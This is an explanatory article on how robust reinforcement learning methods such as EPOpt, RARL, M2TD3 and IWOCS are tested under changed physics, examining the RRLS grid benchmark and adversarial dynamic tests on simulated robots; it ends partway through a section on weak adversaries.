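# Benchmarks for testing robust reinforcement learning under changed dynamics

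## What a test under changed dynamics measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may encounter. Agents that control robots and similar machines mostly learn in a physics simulator, because trials on real hardware are slow and expensive. Every mass and friction coefficient in the simulator must be set to a specific value, and the real machine's values will be somewhat different. Robust reinforcement learning aims to find policies that still work despite these differences. A benchmark for it takes a trained policy, changes the physics and measures how much reward the policy still collects.

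The hopper, a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso and one leg, is a common test case. It earns reward mainly for forward speed, and an episode, or run, ends early if it falls. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used a standard algorithm to train three hopper policies, each at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), and then ran each policy at other masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall over when it tried to move forward. A fourth policy, trained on masses drawn from a bell curve centred on 6, kept hopping over the whole range with almost no loss in performance at any single mass. Testing the policies only at their training masses would have shown little difference between them.

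A further experiment varied torso mass and ground friction together and plotted the returns as a heat map. A policy trained only at the mean values (mass 6, friction 2) performed well over a narrower range of combinations than one trained on a spread of values with extra weight on the hard cases.

### Dynamics, return and the uncertainty set

Researchers usually describe such a task formally as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (for the hopper, positions and velocities of its parts), a set of actions $A$ (torques at three joints), a reward $r(s,a)$ and a transition model $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Researchers call the transition model the dynamics. In a simulator, the physics engine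 and its parameters determine the transition model, so every combination of mass and friction gives a different $p$.

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$ is

$$J(\pi; p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over starting positions and over any randomness in the policy or the physics. Papers often train on this discounted sum and then report the plain sum of rewards over an episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues do so, and on their version of the hopper a return of roughly 2,500 corresponds to getting through the episode without a fall.

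The nominal model $p_0$ is the dynamics with default parameter values. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of transition models, around or near $p_0$, on which the policy should perform well. It is usually given as a range for each parameter. In the hopper experiment with mass and friction, the ranges were 3 to 9 for mass and 1.5 to 2.5 for friction. The policy receives positions and velocities as input but not the hopper's mass, so the same policy has to work for every model in the set.

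The choice of which set of dynamics to test deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that earlier robust methods assume a well-specified, well-tuned set, when an adversary may be able to choose unrealistically hard variations. Tests can have the same problem. If the set includes a friction so low that no policy can hop, every policy's lowest return comes from that setting, and the minimum no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

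### The worst case and the average

The robust objective asks for the policy whose return on its least favourable model is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi; p).$$

Domain randomization, which trains on parameters drawn at random from the same ranges, pursues a different goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\big[J(\pi; p)\big],$$

with $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ standing for a uniform draw from the set. Take an invented case with three models. Policy A returns 3,000, 3,000 and 600 on them, and policy B returns 2,000 on each. A wins on the average, 2,200 to 2,000, and B wins on the worst case, 2,000 to 600. Which one an engineer should prefer depends on what a fall costs and on how often the third model turns up in practice. The average objective needs an answer to the second question, because it needs a weighting over models. The robust objective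 needs only the boundary of the set, and pays for that with caution: it will give up a lot of return on likely models for a small gain on an unlikely one.

EPOpt can optimise objectives between the average and the worst case. It draws a batch of models (240 in the experiments), runs one episode on each and updates the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns. At $\epsilon = 1$ it optimises the average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a smaller $\epsilon$ narrowed the spread of returns but lowered the mean slightly. Even at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the hopper's mean return over a grid of models was 2,889, while its fifth percentile was 1,662.

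The robust objective averages each model's return over starting positions, then takes the minimum over models. A low percentile of episode returns is a slightly different quantity. With one episode per model, a poor return may come from difficult dynamics or an unlucky starting position, and one return is not enough to distinguish the two.

The formula also does not specify when the model is chosen. With a static perturbation, the tester sets the dynamics before the episode and holds them fixed until it ends. A dynamic adversary may pick a new perturbation at every time step, usually after seeing the state.

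### Frozen policies, learning policies and false readings

In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust methods, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) use "robustness" only for performance that holds up without further training. Adaptation is a separate ability, and the EPOpt experiments tested both. In the robustness runs, the policy faced new masses and frictions with its network weights fixed. In the adaptation run, the true mass and friction lay far outside the likely region of the training distribution. After each episode on the target, the method revised its estimate of these parameters and trained the policy again in simulation. It reached a return above 2,500 after five episodes and a good policy after eleven, whereas the standard algorithm starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. A robustness test does not allow those eleven episodes. The distinction is less clear for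 policies with a memory, which can infer from the last few steps that the torso is heavy and change their gait without any change to their network weights. A careful test protocol therefore states whether it admits such policies.

Falsified observations are another problem, in which the hopper's mass and friction stay the same but the policy receives a wrong reading of where its leg is. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish these attacks from the worst-case-dynamics problem, and a policy can handle one well and the other poorly. However, the survey by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describes work in which agents trained on adversarially distorted observations also became better at handling altered physical parameters, though nobody had supplied a theory of why.

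### The methods that recur

Nearly every robust method wraps around a standard algorithm, its base learner. Three of these turn up repeatedly:

- TD3 trains a deterministic policy against a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action in each state. It keeps two critics and trusts the lower estimate, which curbs over-optimism.
- SAC also learns from a store of past experience, but its policy is random and earns a bonus for staying so.
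- PPO learns only from fresh episodes and limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO, its predecessor and the learner in the EPOpt experiments, limits the step more strictly.

The base learner itself affects robustness. Moos and colleagues review proofs that the kind of bonus SAC gives for randomness is equivalent, under certain conditions, to optimising against a limited set of altered rewards, and that it gives a lower bound on performance under altered dynamics. Some of the performance of a robust method built on SAC may therefore come from SAC itself.

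**Domain randomization** is the simplest addition to a base learner. The simulator draws new parameters before each episode, and the learner trains as usual. There is no adversary or other search for hard cases, so they appear in training only as often as they are drawn.

**Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL)** adds a second learner whose reward is the negative of the agent's. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues let this adversary push on the hopper's foot with a two-dimensional force of limited size. They trained the agent and the adversary in turn, holding one fixed while the other improved. The method treats an error in the physics as an extra force. Consistent with this, the learned adversary pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the foot was on the ground. After training at a torso mass of 3.53, RARL policies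 kept more of their return than plain TRPO at other masses and frictions, although the adversary had never changed either. Pinto and colleagues also reported steadier training than with TRPO alone, but later papers describe difficulties. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent and then produce overly aggressive disturbances. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) points to convergence problems even in simple linear problems with quadratic costs.

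**NR-MDP**, the noisy-action robust Markov decision process, gives the adversary the same controls as the agent. In Zouitine and colleagues' implementation, the simulator executes the blended action $\alpha a + (1-\alpha)\bar{a}$, where $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's, and $\alpha$ sets how much control the agent keeps. Masses and frictions stay at their nominal values throughout training.

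The critic in **M2TD3** (max-min TD3), $Q(s,a,p)$, takes the model parameters as an input along with the state and action, so it can estimate how the same action would turn out with a heavier torso. The adversary changes the parameters directly to lower this estimate, and the policy changes its actions to raise it.

These methods therefore train agents on different kinds of change. If a test changes masses, domain randomization and M2TD3 will normally have trained the agent on changed masses, while RARL will have trained it on forces and NR-MDP on corrupted actions.

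### From private tests to shared ones

For years each method came with its own test. The first two hopper studies, by Rajeswaran and colleagues (EPOpt) and Pinto and colleagues (RARL), both used TRPO and policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. But the EPOpt hopper had a torso mass centred on 6, a 12-number state and a slightly modified reward, while the RARL hopper had a torso mass of 3.53 and an 11-number state. A reader therefore cannot tell which method is more robust by comparing a return of 2,900 on the EPOpt hopper with 3,600 on the RARL hopper. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern as evaluation in "distinct, one-off environments" and add that such environments may be over-fitted to the algorithm under test.

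*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented the Real-World RL suite, an early shared resource. The suite adds eight kinds of real-world difficulty, such as delays, faulty sensors and safety constraints, to an existing set of simulated control tasks. Changing dynamics is part of one of these eight. A user can alter, for instance, the pole length in a task where a cart must swing up and balance a pole, the thigh length of a two-legged walker, or the contact friction of a four-legged robot.

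The paper reports two experiments on changed dynamics that measure different things. In the first, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained a policy under nominal conditions, then ran it with one parameter altered at a time. The policy failed completely in many instances. This experiment tests robustness in the sense used here. In the second, the parameters changed from episode to episode during training, either by uniform draws or in a cycle that imitated equipment wearing out and being replaced. Wider ranges slowed learning. The researchers scored the agent by its mean return over the last 100 training episodes, reasoning that a real system has no separate evaluation phase, so the score reflects learning under change more than the resilience of a finished policy.

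The suite grades these ranges into four levels of difficulty. For the pole, whose default length is 1.0, the easiest range is 0.9 to 1.1 and the hardest is 0.3 to 3.0. For the humanoid robot, the published default joint damping is 0.1. The easiest range is 0.6 to 0.8, and only the hardest range extends down to the default. The suite defines difficulty by the width of the range, which does not always correspond to distance from the default.

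The 2020 paper tested two strong general-purpose algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to show that even good agents struggle when the dynamics change. It did not compare robust methods, so its results don't show whether RARL handles changed dynamics better than domain randomization.

Zouitine and colleagues cite the survey by Moos and colleagues for the absence of standardised benchmarks, which the survey's outlook does report. Moos and colleagues also found no coherent baseline for comparing robust methods with one another, since most papers compare a new method only with non-robust ones. They found no consistent measure of robustness either. Experiments mostly vary a few physical parameters, while realistic problems seldom involve only one. Moos and colleagues based these findings on the literature and ran no comparison of their own, but the EPOpt and RARL experiments both fit the description. The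 survey recommends a common set of tasks and an evaluation of the existing methods on it.

RRLS responded directly to the complaint about inconsistent evaluation, with fixed parameter ranges and robust methods built on one base learner. Robust-Gymnasium followed with a much wider choice of disturbances. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) still make the same complaint. They say they built *RobustRLlib*, which puts 17 robust algorithms behind a single interface, because researchers typically evaluate these methods in different environments and under different shifts.

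## Fixed changes to masses and frictions, tested on a grid

RRLS, released in June 2024, tests a policy against static perturbations by running it on a fixed list of simulators with altered masses and frictions. The parameter ranges and the layout of the list come from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced M2TD3. That paper assumes that the real machine corresponds to one setting of the simulator's parameters, unknown but constant within an episode. In one of its two examples, robot arms from the same production line differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, and a single controller has to run them all. In the other, an arm wears with age, but so slowly that its dynamics hardly change during one short episode. A static test suits both cases, but it would not suit an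 arm whose load shifts while it is moving.

### How RRLS builds its list of models

The suite has six tasks, all simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. In four of them, a robot has to move forward. Hopper, the robot from the EPOpt and RARL experiments, has one leg, Walker has two, and HalfCheetah has a front and a back leg. These three move in a plane, while Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. In HumanoidStandup, a human-shaped robot starts on the ground and has to stand up, and in InvertedPendulum, a cart has to balance a pole. The pendulum task has one control and a state of four numbers, while the humanoid task has 17 controls and a state of 376 numbers.

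All six follow Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks, and RRLS adds two functions to it. `get_params` returns the current masses and frictions, and `set_params` overwrites them in the physics engine. A user can also supply new values when an episode starts, which is enough for a static test.

Users can change more parameters than the ready-made tests do. Ant has 13 adjustable masses, and Hopper has an adjustable friction coefficient and four adjustable masses. Each ready-made test set varies one, two or three parameters, and the number in its name shows how many. Hopper 1 varies friction, Hopper 2 adds the torso mass, and Hopper 3 adds the thigh mass. InvertedPendulum has only two adjustable parameters, so it has no three-parameter set.

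The function `generate_evaluation_set` takes the ranges and a number of values per parameter, and returns one environment for every combination. The values are evenly spaced. With ten per parameter, $d$ parameters give $10^d$ models. The tester runs the policy $n$ times on each model $p_k$, adds up the rewards of each episode to get $R_{k,1}, \dots, R_{k,n}$, and computes

$$\hat J_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{k,i}, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_k \hat J_k, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{10^d}\sum_{k} \hat J_k.$$

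Tanabe and colleagues used $n = 30$. Zouitine and colleagues used $n = 5$ in the RRLS experiments.

It is less clear whether the ten values include both ends of a range. SuReLI, the research team that publishes the RRLS code, writes in its README that each range is divided into 10 segments and that the three-parameter Ant set has $10^3$ environments. Ten segments have eleven boundaries, so a grid that used all of them would have $11^3 = 1{,}331$ environments. The two figures in the README can both be right if the code uses the lower edge of each segment and leaves out the top of the range.

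*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author and the same ranges, supports this reading. It lists the worst models found in its experiments, with torso masses for Ant of 0.1, 0.39, 0.68, 1.26, 2.13, 2.42 and 2.71. These values all fit a grid that starts at the lower end of the range, 0.1, and rises in steps of 0.29, a tenth of the range. The upper end, 3.0, is not listed. The paper's average scores use 100 models for two parameters and 1,000 for three, which is consistent with ten values per parameter. Ten values on this grid would end at 2.71, one step short of 3.0. If RRLS builds its mesh in the same way, it never tests the highest masses or frictions in its stated ranges.

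### What the grid costs

An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so testing a policy for five episodes on each of 1,000 models takes up to 5 million simulation steps. The actual number is often lower because falls end episodes early. Zouitine and colleagues trained each RRLS policy for 5 million steps, so testing a policy can take as many steps as training it, although each test step takes less computation because the networks are no longer learning. The RRLS experiments covered five methods on five tasks with ten training seeds each, which makes 250 policies and up to 1.25 billion test steps.

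The original protocol requires even more steps. Tanabe and colleagues ran 30 episodes per model, so testing one policy on a three-parameter set took up to 30 million steps, six times as many as training. With a single parameter, testing takes at most 300,000 steps, compared with 2 million for training.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of models by ten. A grid over one of RRLS's six-dimensional force perturbations would need a million models and up to 5 billion steps per policy, and a grid over all 13 of Ant's masses would need ten trillion models. Moos and colleagues complained that experiments vary only a few physical parameters at a time, and this growth is probably part of the reason.

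A tester can choose a coarser grid. SuReLI's example code uses three values per parameter, which cuts a three-parameter test to 27 models and at most 135,000 steps. With three values, neighbouring friction values for Hopper are at least 0.97 apart on a range 2.9 wide.

### What the ranges contain

The RRLS ranges are far wider than any manufacturing error, even though the production-line example suggests small deviations. The table gives the three-parameter sets for four of the tasks. Its last column shows both ends of each range divided by the nominal value.

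| Task | Parameter | Nominal value | Range | Range as a multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.30–9.1 |
| Ant | front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.25–75 |
| Ant | front right leg mass | 0.06 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.17–50 |
| HalfCheetah | friction | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.25–10 |
| HalfCheetah | torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1–7.0 | 0.016–1.1 |
| HalfCheetah | back thigh mass | 1.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.065–2.0 |
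| Hopper | friction | 1.00 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.10–3.0 |
| Hopper | torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.028–0.85 |
| Hopper | thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.025–1.02 |
| Walker | friction | 0.7 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.14–5.7 |
| Walker | torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–5.0 | 0.028–1.4 |
| Walker | thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1–6.0 | 0.025–1.5 |

Ant's torso can reach about nine times its nominal mass but can only fall to about a third of it. Its front left leg can reach 75 times its nominal mass, which makes that leg nine times as heavy as the nominal torso. The grid makes the imbalance worse because its values are evenly spaced in mass rather than in ratio. For each of Ant's three parameters, only one of the ten values lies below the nominal mass. Both front legs weigh at least five times their nominal mass in 810 of the 1,000 models, so an average over the grid mostly reflects robots with very heavy front legs.

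HalfCheetah's torso has the opposite imbalance. Its nominal mass is close to the top of the range, so at least nine of the ten mesh values are lighter. High scores on Ant and HalfCheetah therefore reflect tolerance of rather different changes, even though the torso mass varies in both.

Hopper's torso is the strangest entry because its nominal mass, 3.53, lies outside the range. The nominal value is not a misprint, since the RARL experiments also used it. Tanabe and colleagues write that their ranges "mostly included" the default values, which allows for exceptions. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson print the same range and nominal value as the RRLS paper, but the two papers share a lead author, so the later table could repeat an error from the RRLS table.

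If the range is right, the heaviest torso in Hopper 2 and Hopper 3 has at most 85 per cent of the nominal mass, so a policy trained only on the nominal model is tested only with torsos lighter than the one it trained with. Walker has the same nominal torso mass but a range up to 5.0, so some of its test models are close to the training conditions. Methods that train on the tested range, such as M2TD3 and domain randomization, don't have this disadvantage on either task. The Hopper grid also has no return from the unchanged model to compare the others with.

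The two Hopper sets are also hard to compare. Hopper 1 changes only friction and leaves the torso mass at 3.53, and Hopper 2 contains none of Hopper 1's models. A drop in score from Hopper 1 to Hopper 2 therefore combines the effects of a second uncertain parameter and a lighter torso.

The effect of leaving the nominal model out of the range depends on the base learner. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson trained SAC on the nominal models alone and measured a worst-case return of about 1,400 on Hopper 2. Tanabe and colleagues measured 533 on the same set for M2TD3, which had trained on the range. A policy trained outside the range therefore does not necessarily score low.

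The width of a range can also change which method does better. Besides the 17 sets that RRLS adopted, Tanabe and colleagues tested two with smaller ranges, Small HalfCheetah 1 and Small Hopper 1. On both, domain randomization had a better worst case than M2TD3, with 6,760 against 5,270 for HalfCheetah and 3,420 against 2,880 for Hopper. On the wide friction range for HalfCheetah, the two methods scored about the same, at 3,190 and 3,140. On the wide range for Hopper, M2TD3 led by 621 to 528, but the lower figure had a standard error of 255, so the lead means little. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average. On a narrow range, the benefit of the worst-case objective may be too small to make up for this instability. RRLS users can define narrow ranges, but the ready-made sets contain only wide ones.

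### What a grid can miss

The lowest expected return on a grid $G$ can never be lower than the lowest over the whole set $\mathcal{P}$, because every model on the grid also belongs to the set:

$$\min_{p \in G} J(\pi; p) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; p).$$

A grid therefore tends to make a policy look safer than it is. Random variation tends to make it look less safe, because the lowest of 1,000 noisy five-episode averages will usually fall below the true minimum on the grid. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

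How much a grid misses depends on how sharply the return changes between neighbouring values. If the return never changes by more than $L$ per unit of friction and the grid values are $h$ apart, the return between two grid values can be at most $Lh/2$ below the lower of the returns at those values. This guarantee is useful for a smooth task but close to worthless for a hopper, because a fall cuts the return abruptly, so $L$ can be enormous. For example, a policy might hop well at frictions of 0.39 and 0.68 but soon fall at 0.5 because its foot slips at the wrong moment in each stride. A grid that tests only 0.39 and 0.68 would miss the fall. Halving the spacing would help, but with three parameters it multiplies the number of models by about eight.

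The worst models are often not at the extremes, so testing only the extreme values would miss them, though it would take fewer tests. In the lists that Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson published, the worst model for Hopper 2 has the lightest torso on the mesh but a friction of 2.13, well inside the range. On HalfCheetah 3, the first search ended at a friction of 2.44, a torso mass of 5.62 and a thigh mass of 0.39, none of which is at an end of its range. The worst model also depends on the policy, so a tester can't find the hard models once and reuse them for every policy. For the initial policy on Ant 3, the worst model had a torso mass of 0.68, a very light front left leg (0.01) and a front right leg of 0.309, about five times its nominal mass. In four of the ten runs, the search later settled on a torso of 2.13 and front legs of 0.309 and 1.804.

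The missing upper ends of the ranges may also matter, because when the worst tested point lies at the edge of the mesh, a worse one may lie just beyond it. On HalfCheetah 2, every search in all ten runs stopped at a friction of 3.61, the highest value on the mesh, although the range extends to 4.0. On HumanoidStandup 2, the worst model for the initial policy had the highest torso mass (14.41) and foot mass (7.21) on the mesh, although those ranges extend to 16.0 and 8.0.

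### Searching for the worst model

An optimiser can search for the worst model without a grid by using earlier results to choose where to test next. M2TD3 does this during training, but it follows the critic's gradient, so its search can get stuck at a setting that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep five candidate worst models at once. When they varied the pole mass of InvertedPendulum, the final policy's worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors were about 90 to 130, so the difference between five and ten candidates could be noise, but the difference between one and ten is less likely to be.

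Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson's method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), turns the robust problem into a series of ordinary ones. It starts with a policy trained by domain randomization and searches for the model on which that policy does worst. It then uses SAC to train a specialist on that model for 800,000 steps. IWOCS adds the specialist to the policy, repeats the search, and trains the next specialist on the new worst model. It stops when the return on the worst model matches what the specialists' critics predict, or after three rounds with two varying parameters and four rounds with three.

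To choose an action, IWOCS follows the specialist with the lowest estimated return from the current state. In effect, it acts as if the least favourable model found so far were the real one. A specialist's estimates are unreliable in states it never visited in training, so each specialist also has a network that predicts the next state. If the prediction error exceeds a threshold, IWOCS ignores that specialist. If it ignores all of them, it uses the original domain-randomization policy.

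Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson built a grid world of 36 cells in which an agent walks to a goal through one of three corridors while wind may blow it back. A single number with only 25 possible settings controls the wind strength, so the program can test every setting, with 300 runs for each. IWOCS found the worst wind after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration, an established exact method for such problems.

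IWOCS searches the continuous MuJoCo ranges with CMA-ES, a sampling-based optimiser. CMA-ES draws a batch of parameter settings from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the policy on each, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the lowest returns. It needs no gradient, and its random draws help it escape local minima. One search tries 600 settings in six batches of 100, which is more than the 100 models in a two-parameter grid but fewer than the 1,000 in a three-parameter one. The difference would be much larger with six parameters, where a grid needs a million models, but the experiments stop at three, and 600 settings might not be enough for six. Each setting is also tested for only one episode, so the search may pick a model because of an unlucky starting position.

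IWOCS repeats the search for ten values of the prediction-error threshold, which takes 6,000 episodes per round, or up to 6 million steps at 1,000 steps per episode. The training budget of 4 or 5 million steps, set to match that of Tanabe and colleagues, is already reached without these episodes. For the same number of training steps, plain SAC took 18 to 25 hours per task and IWOCS took 36 to 48.

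To check CMA-ES, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson also ran IWOCS with a plain grid search. They normalized the scores so that TD3 trained on the nominal model gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. Averaged over eleven tasks, the worst-case score was 1.88 with CMA-ES and 2.04 with the grid. The grid version scored higher on nine tasks, tied on InvertedPendulum, and scored lower only on Ant 3.

These figures don't show which search finds worse models. The final scores come from a uniform grid, apparently the same one that the grid version searches, so that version trains its specialists on the same models used to score it. If CMA-ES finds a worse model between the mesh points, a specialist for it makes the policy safer but may add nothing to the score. A fairer check would run both searches on one frozen policy and compare the lowest returns they find. The figures do show that, with at most three parameters,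 CMA-ES produces policies nearly as strong on the grid as those from an exhaustive search of it.

The Hopper scores, which range from 4.64 to 6.52, also raise both averages a lot. Without the two Hopper tasks, the averages fall to 1.08 for CMA-ES and 1.22 for the grid. SAC trained only on the nominal model already beat M2TD3 on Hopper, so some of the gain there may come from changing the base learner.

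IWOCS did poorly on Ant. On Ant 2, the grid version scored 0.27 and the CMA-ES version scored −0.27, which is worse than TD3 without robust training. On Ant 3, they scored 0.28 and 0.43, still well below M2TD3. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson conjecture that the wide ranges caused these results. They argue that an ant with almost no mass and friction moves chaotically, and that SAC can't learn a good specialist from such data within its budget. The published Ant sets vary only masses, so friction can't be part of the explanation. The mass explanation fits Ant 2, where the search found the lightest torso and the lightest leg on the mesh in nine of ten runs. It fits Ant 3 less well, since most of the worst models there had at least one heavy front leg. Too few training steps is probably not the main cause either, since performance improved only marginally when the researchers gave SAC more steps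 per round.

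## Perturbations chosen by an adversary during the test

Where a grid test holds the physics fixed, a dynamic test lets an adversary change it at every time step to make the policy's return as low as possible. Whatever the agent loses the adversary gains, so researchers treat the test as a two-player zero-sum game. The adversary has a policy of its own, $\bar\pi$, which takes the current state and the agent's action and picks a transition model from the uncertainty set. For a finished agent policy $\pi$, the two protocols measure

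$$V_{\text{static}} = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; p), \qquad V_{\text{dynamic}} = \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi; \bar\pi),$$

where $J(\pi;\bar\pi)$ is the expected return when the model at step $t$ is $p_t = \bar\pi(s_t,a_t)$. The adversary is free to pick the same model at every step, so it can always do at least as much damage as the worst fixed model. The dynamic value is therefore never higher than the static one.

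It can be much lower. Suppose a two-step episode has no discounting and two possible models, L and H. The reward at each step depends only on the model used at that step.

| Model | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L throughout | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| H throughout | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| H, then L | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This policy scores 12 in the worst case of a static test, but 4 in a dynamic test where an adversary switches from H to L. A second policy that earns 5 at every step under both models would score 10 on either test. The first policy therefore ranks higher than the second on the static test but lower on the dynamic one.

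Which ranking matters depends on the machine. The static ranking suits robot arms with manufacturing errors. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car braking on an icy road, where the friction can differ from one state to the next. A test with a single friction value per episode would miss this variation.

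### Rectangularity

The standard theory of robust Markov decision processes says that the static and dynamic values are equal, which seems to contradict the example. The theory assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. Formally, the uncertainty set is a product,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may pick after action $a$ in state $s$.

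The argument for equality assumes that the agent's policy depends only on the current state. With that policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are next-state distributions. This process has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever the same state and action recur. Researchers usually cite a 2005 lemma by Garud Iyengar for this step. The choices for every state and action together form a complete transition model, which the set contains because it is a product. A tester who fixed this model before the episode would therefore do exactly as much damage as the adversary.

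In the two-step example, the steps occur in different states. A rectangular set that contains L and H must also contain a third model that behaves like H in the first state and like L in the second, so the static worst case is also 4.

Masses and frictions violate the rectangularity assumption because each is a single number that affects every state. A heavy torso might hurt the hopper most at take-off and a light one on landing, but no single mass gives both. The adversary's best choices across states then match no single model in the set, and the dynamic value can be lower than every static value. Zouitine and colleagues describe their mass and friction sets as non-rectangular in the RRLS paper.

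This affects training too. M2TD3 and similar methods let the adversary choose new parameters at each step, so they train the policy for the dynamic game, but RRLS then scores it on fixed models. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, illustrate the problem with a pendulum whose mass and rod length can jump to unrelated values from one step to the next. They argue that a policy trained this way becomes overcautious because it guards against sequences of parameter values that may never occur.

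### Forces, shared controls and masses

RRLS includes a second family of uncertainty sets, taken from RARL, in which the adversary applies forces to named body parts. Each force component can range from −3 to 3.

| Task | Body parts | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso, front left leg, front right leg | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | torso, back foot, front foot | 6 |
| HumanoidStandup | torso, right thigh, left foot | 6 |
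| Walker | leg, left foot | 4 |
| Hopper | foot | 2 |
| InvertedPendulum | pole | 2 |

The InvertedPendulum entry gives two dimensions but names only one force, so either the number or the list is presumably wrong. The nominal model, with no force, lies at the centre of every force range, whereas the mass ranges are lopsided around it. RRLS supplies default evaluation sets only for masses and frictions, so a user who wants to test with forces has to provide the adversary. RRLS includes a wrapper that adds the adversary's controls to the environment.

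NR-MDP's adversary shares the agent's controls. If torques run from −1 to 1 and the agent's share $\alpha$ is 0.9, the adversary can shift a torque by at most 0.2, so an agent that asks for full torque still gets at least 0.8. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in the next, so the uncertainty is rectangular. The adversary can act only through the motors, so it can't push on the torso or make the floor slippery.

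Curi and colleagues had already tested these kinds of change separately in 2021. Their method, RH-UCRL, learns a model of the physics together with an estimate of how uncertain that model is. The agent plans as if the uncertain parts will turn out well for it, and the adversary plans as if they will turn out badly for the agent, so both explore. The researchers ran three tests on six simulated robots:

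- In the adversarial test, the opponent applied RARL's forces.
- In the action test, agent and opponent shared the controls, as in NR-MDP.
- In the parameter test, the robot's mass changed between training and testing. Curi and colleagues treat this as an adversary that cannot see the state, which makes the perturbation static.

RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns in the adversarial test and, in most cases, the best in the action test. Simplified versions that explore less performed better in the action test than in the adversarial one. Curi and colleagues suggest that sharing controls with an adversary, as in the action test, already makes an agent explore enough. A method's result under shared controls therefore poorly predicts its result under outside forces.

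The RRLS experiments suggest the same conclusion. Zouitine and colleagues ran each trained RARL and NR-MDP policy for ten episodes against the adversary it had trained with. The table compares those returns with the same methods' worst cases on the fixed grid of masses and frictions.

| Task | RARL, own adversary | NR-MDP, own adversary | RARL, grid worst case | NR-MDP, grid worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
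| Ant | 2,900 | 5,580 | 960 | −745 |
| HalfCheetah | −74 | 10,990 | −212 | −819 |
| Hopper | 1,040 | 3,140 | 170 | 6 |
| HumanoidStandup | 98,400 | 93,700 | 67,822 | 48,318 |
| Walker | 3,450 | 5,170 | 360 | 16 |

NR-MDP scored higher against its own adversary than RARL did against its own on four of the five tasks, and the gap on HumanoidStandup is well within RARL's spread of 33,600. On the grid, NR-MDP had the lowest worst-case score of all five methods on every task, below even TD3 without robust training. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking RARL and NR-MDP by the first two columns because the two methods trained on different uncertainty sets. NR-MDP's adversary had a share of the controls and RARL's had different powers, so the two columns report results on different tests.

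RARL's adversary in these runs probably chose the masses and frictions, rather than pushing on the hopper's foot as it did in 2017. The RRLS experiments use the three-parameter sets of masses and frictions. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* describes RARL's adversary as choosing those parameters and reports identical grid scores for RARL. An adversary that can change HalfCheetah's torso mass from 7.0 to 0.1 within a stride would help explain a return of −74.

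### Weak adversaries and high scores

Nobody can compute the dynamic value exactly for a simulated robot, because the adversary's policy could be any function of the state and action. Testers instead train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. If $\hat\pi$ is the adversary they end up with,

$$J(\pi; \hat\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi; \bar\pi).$$

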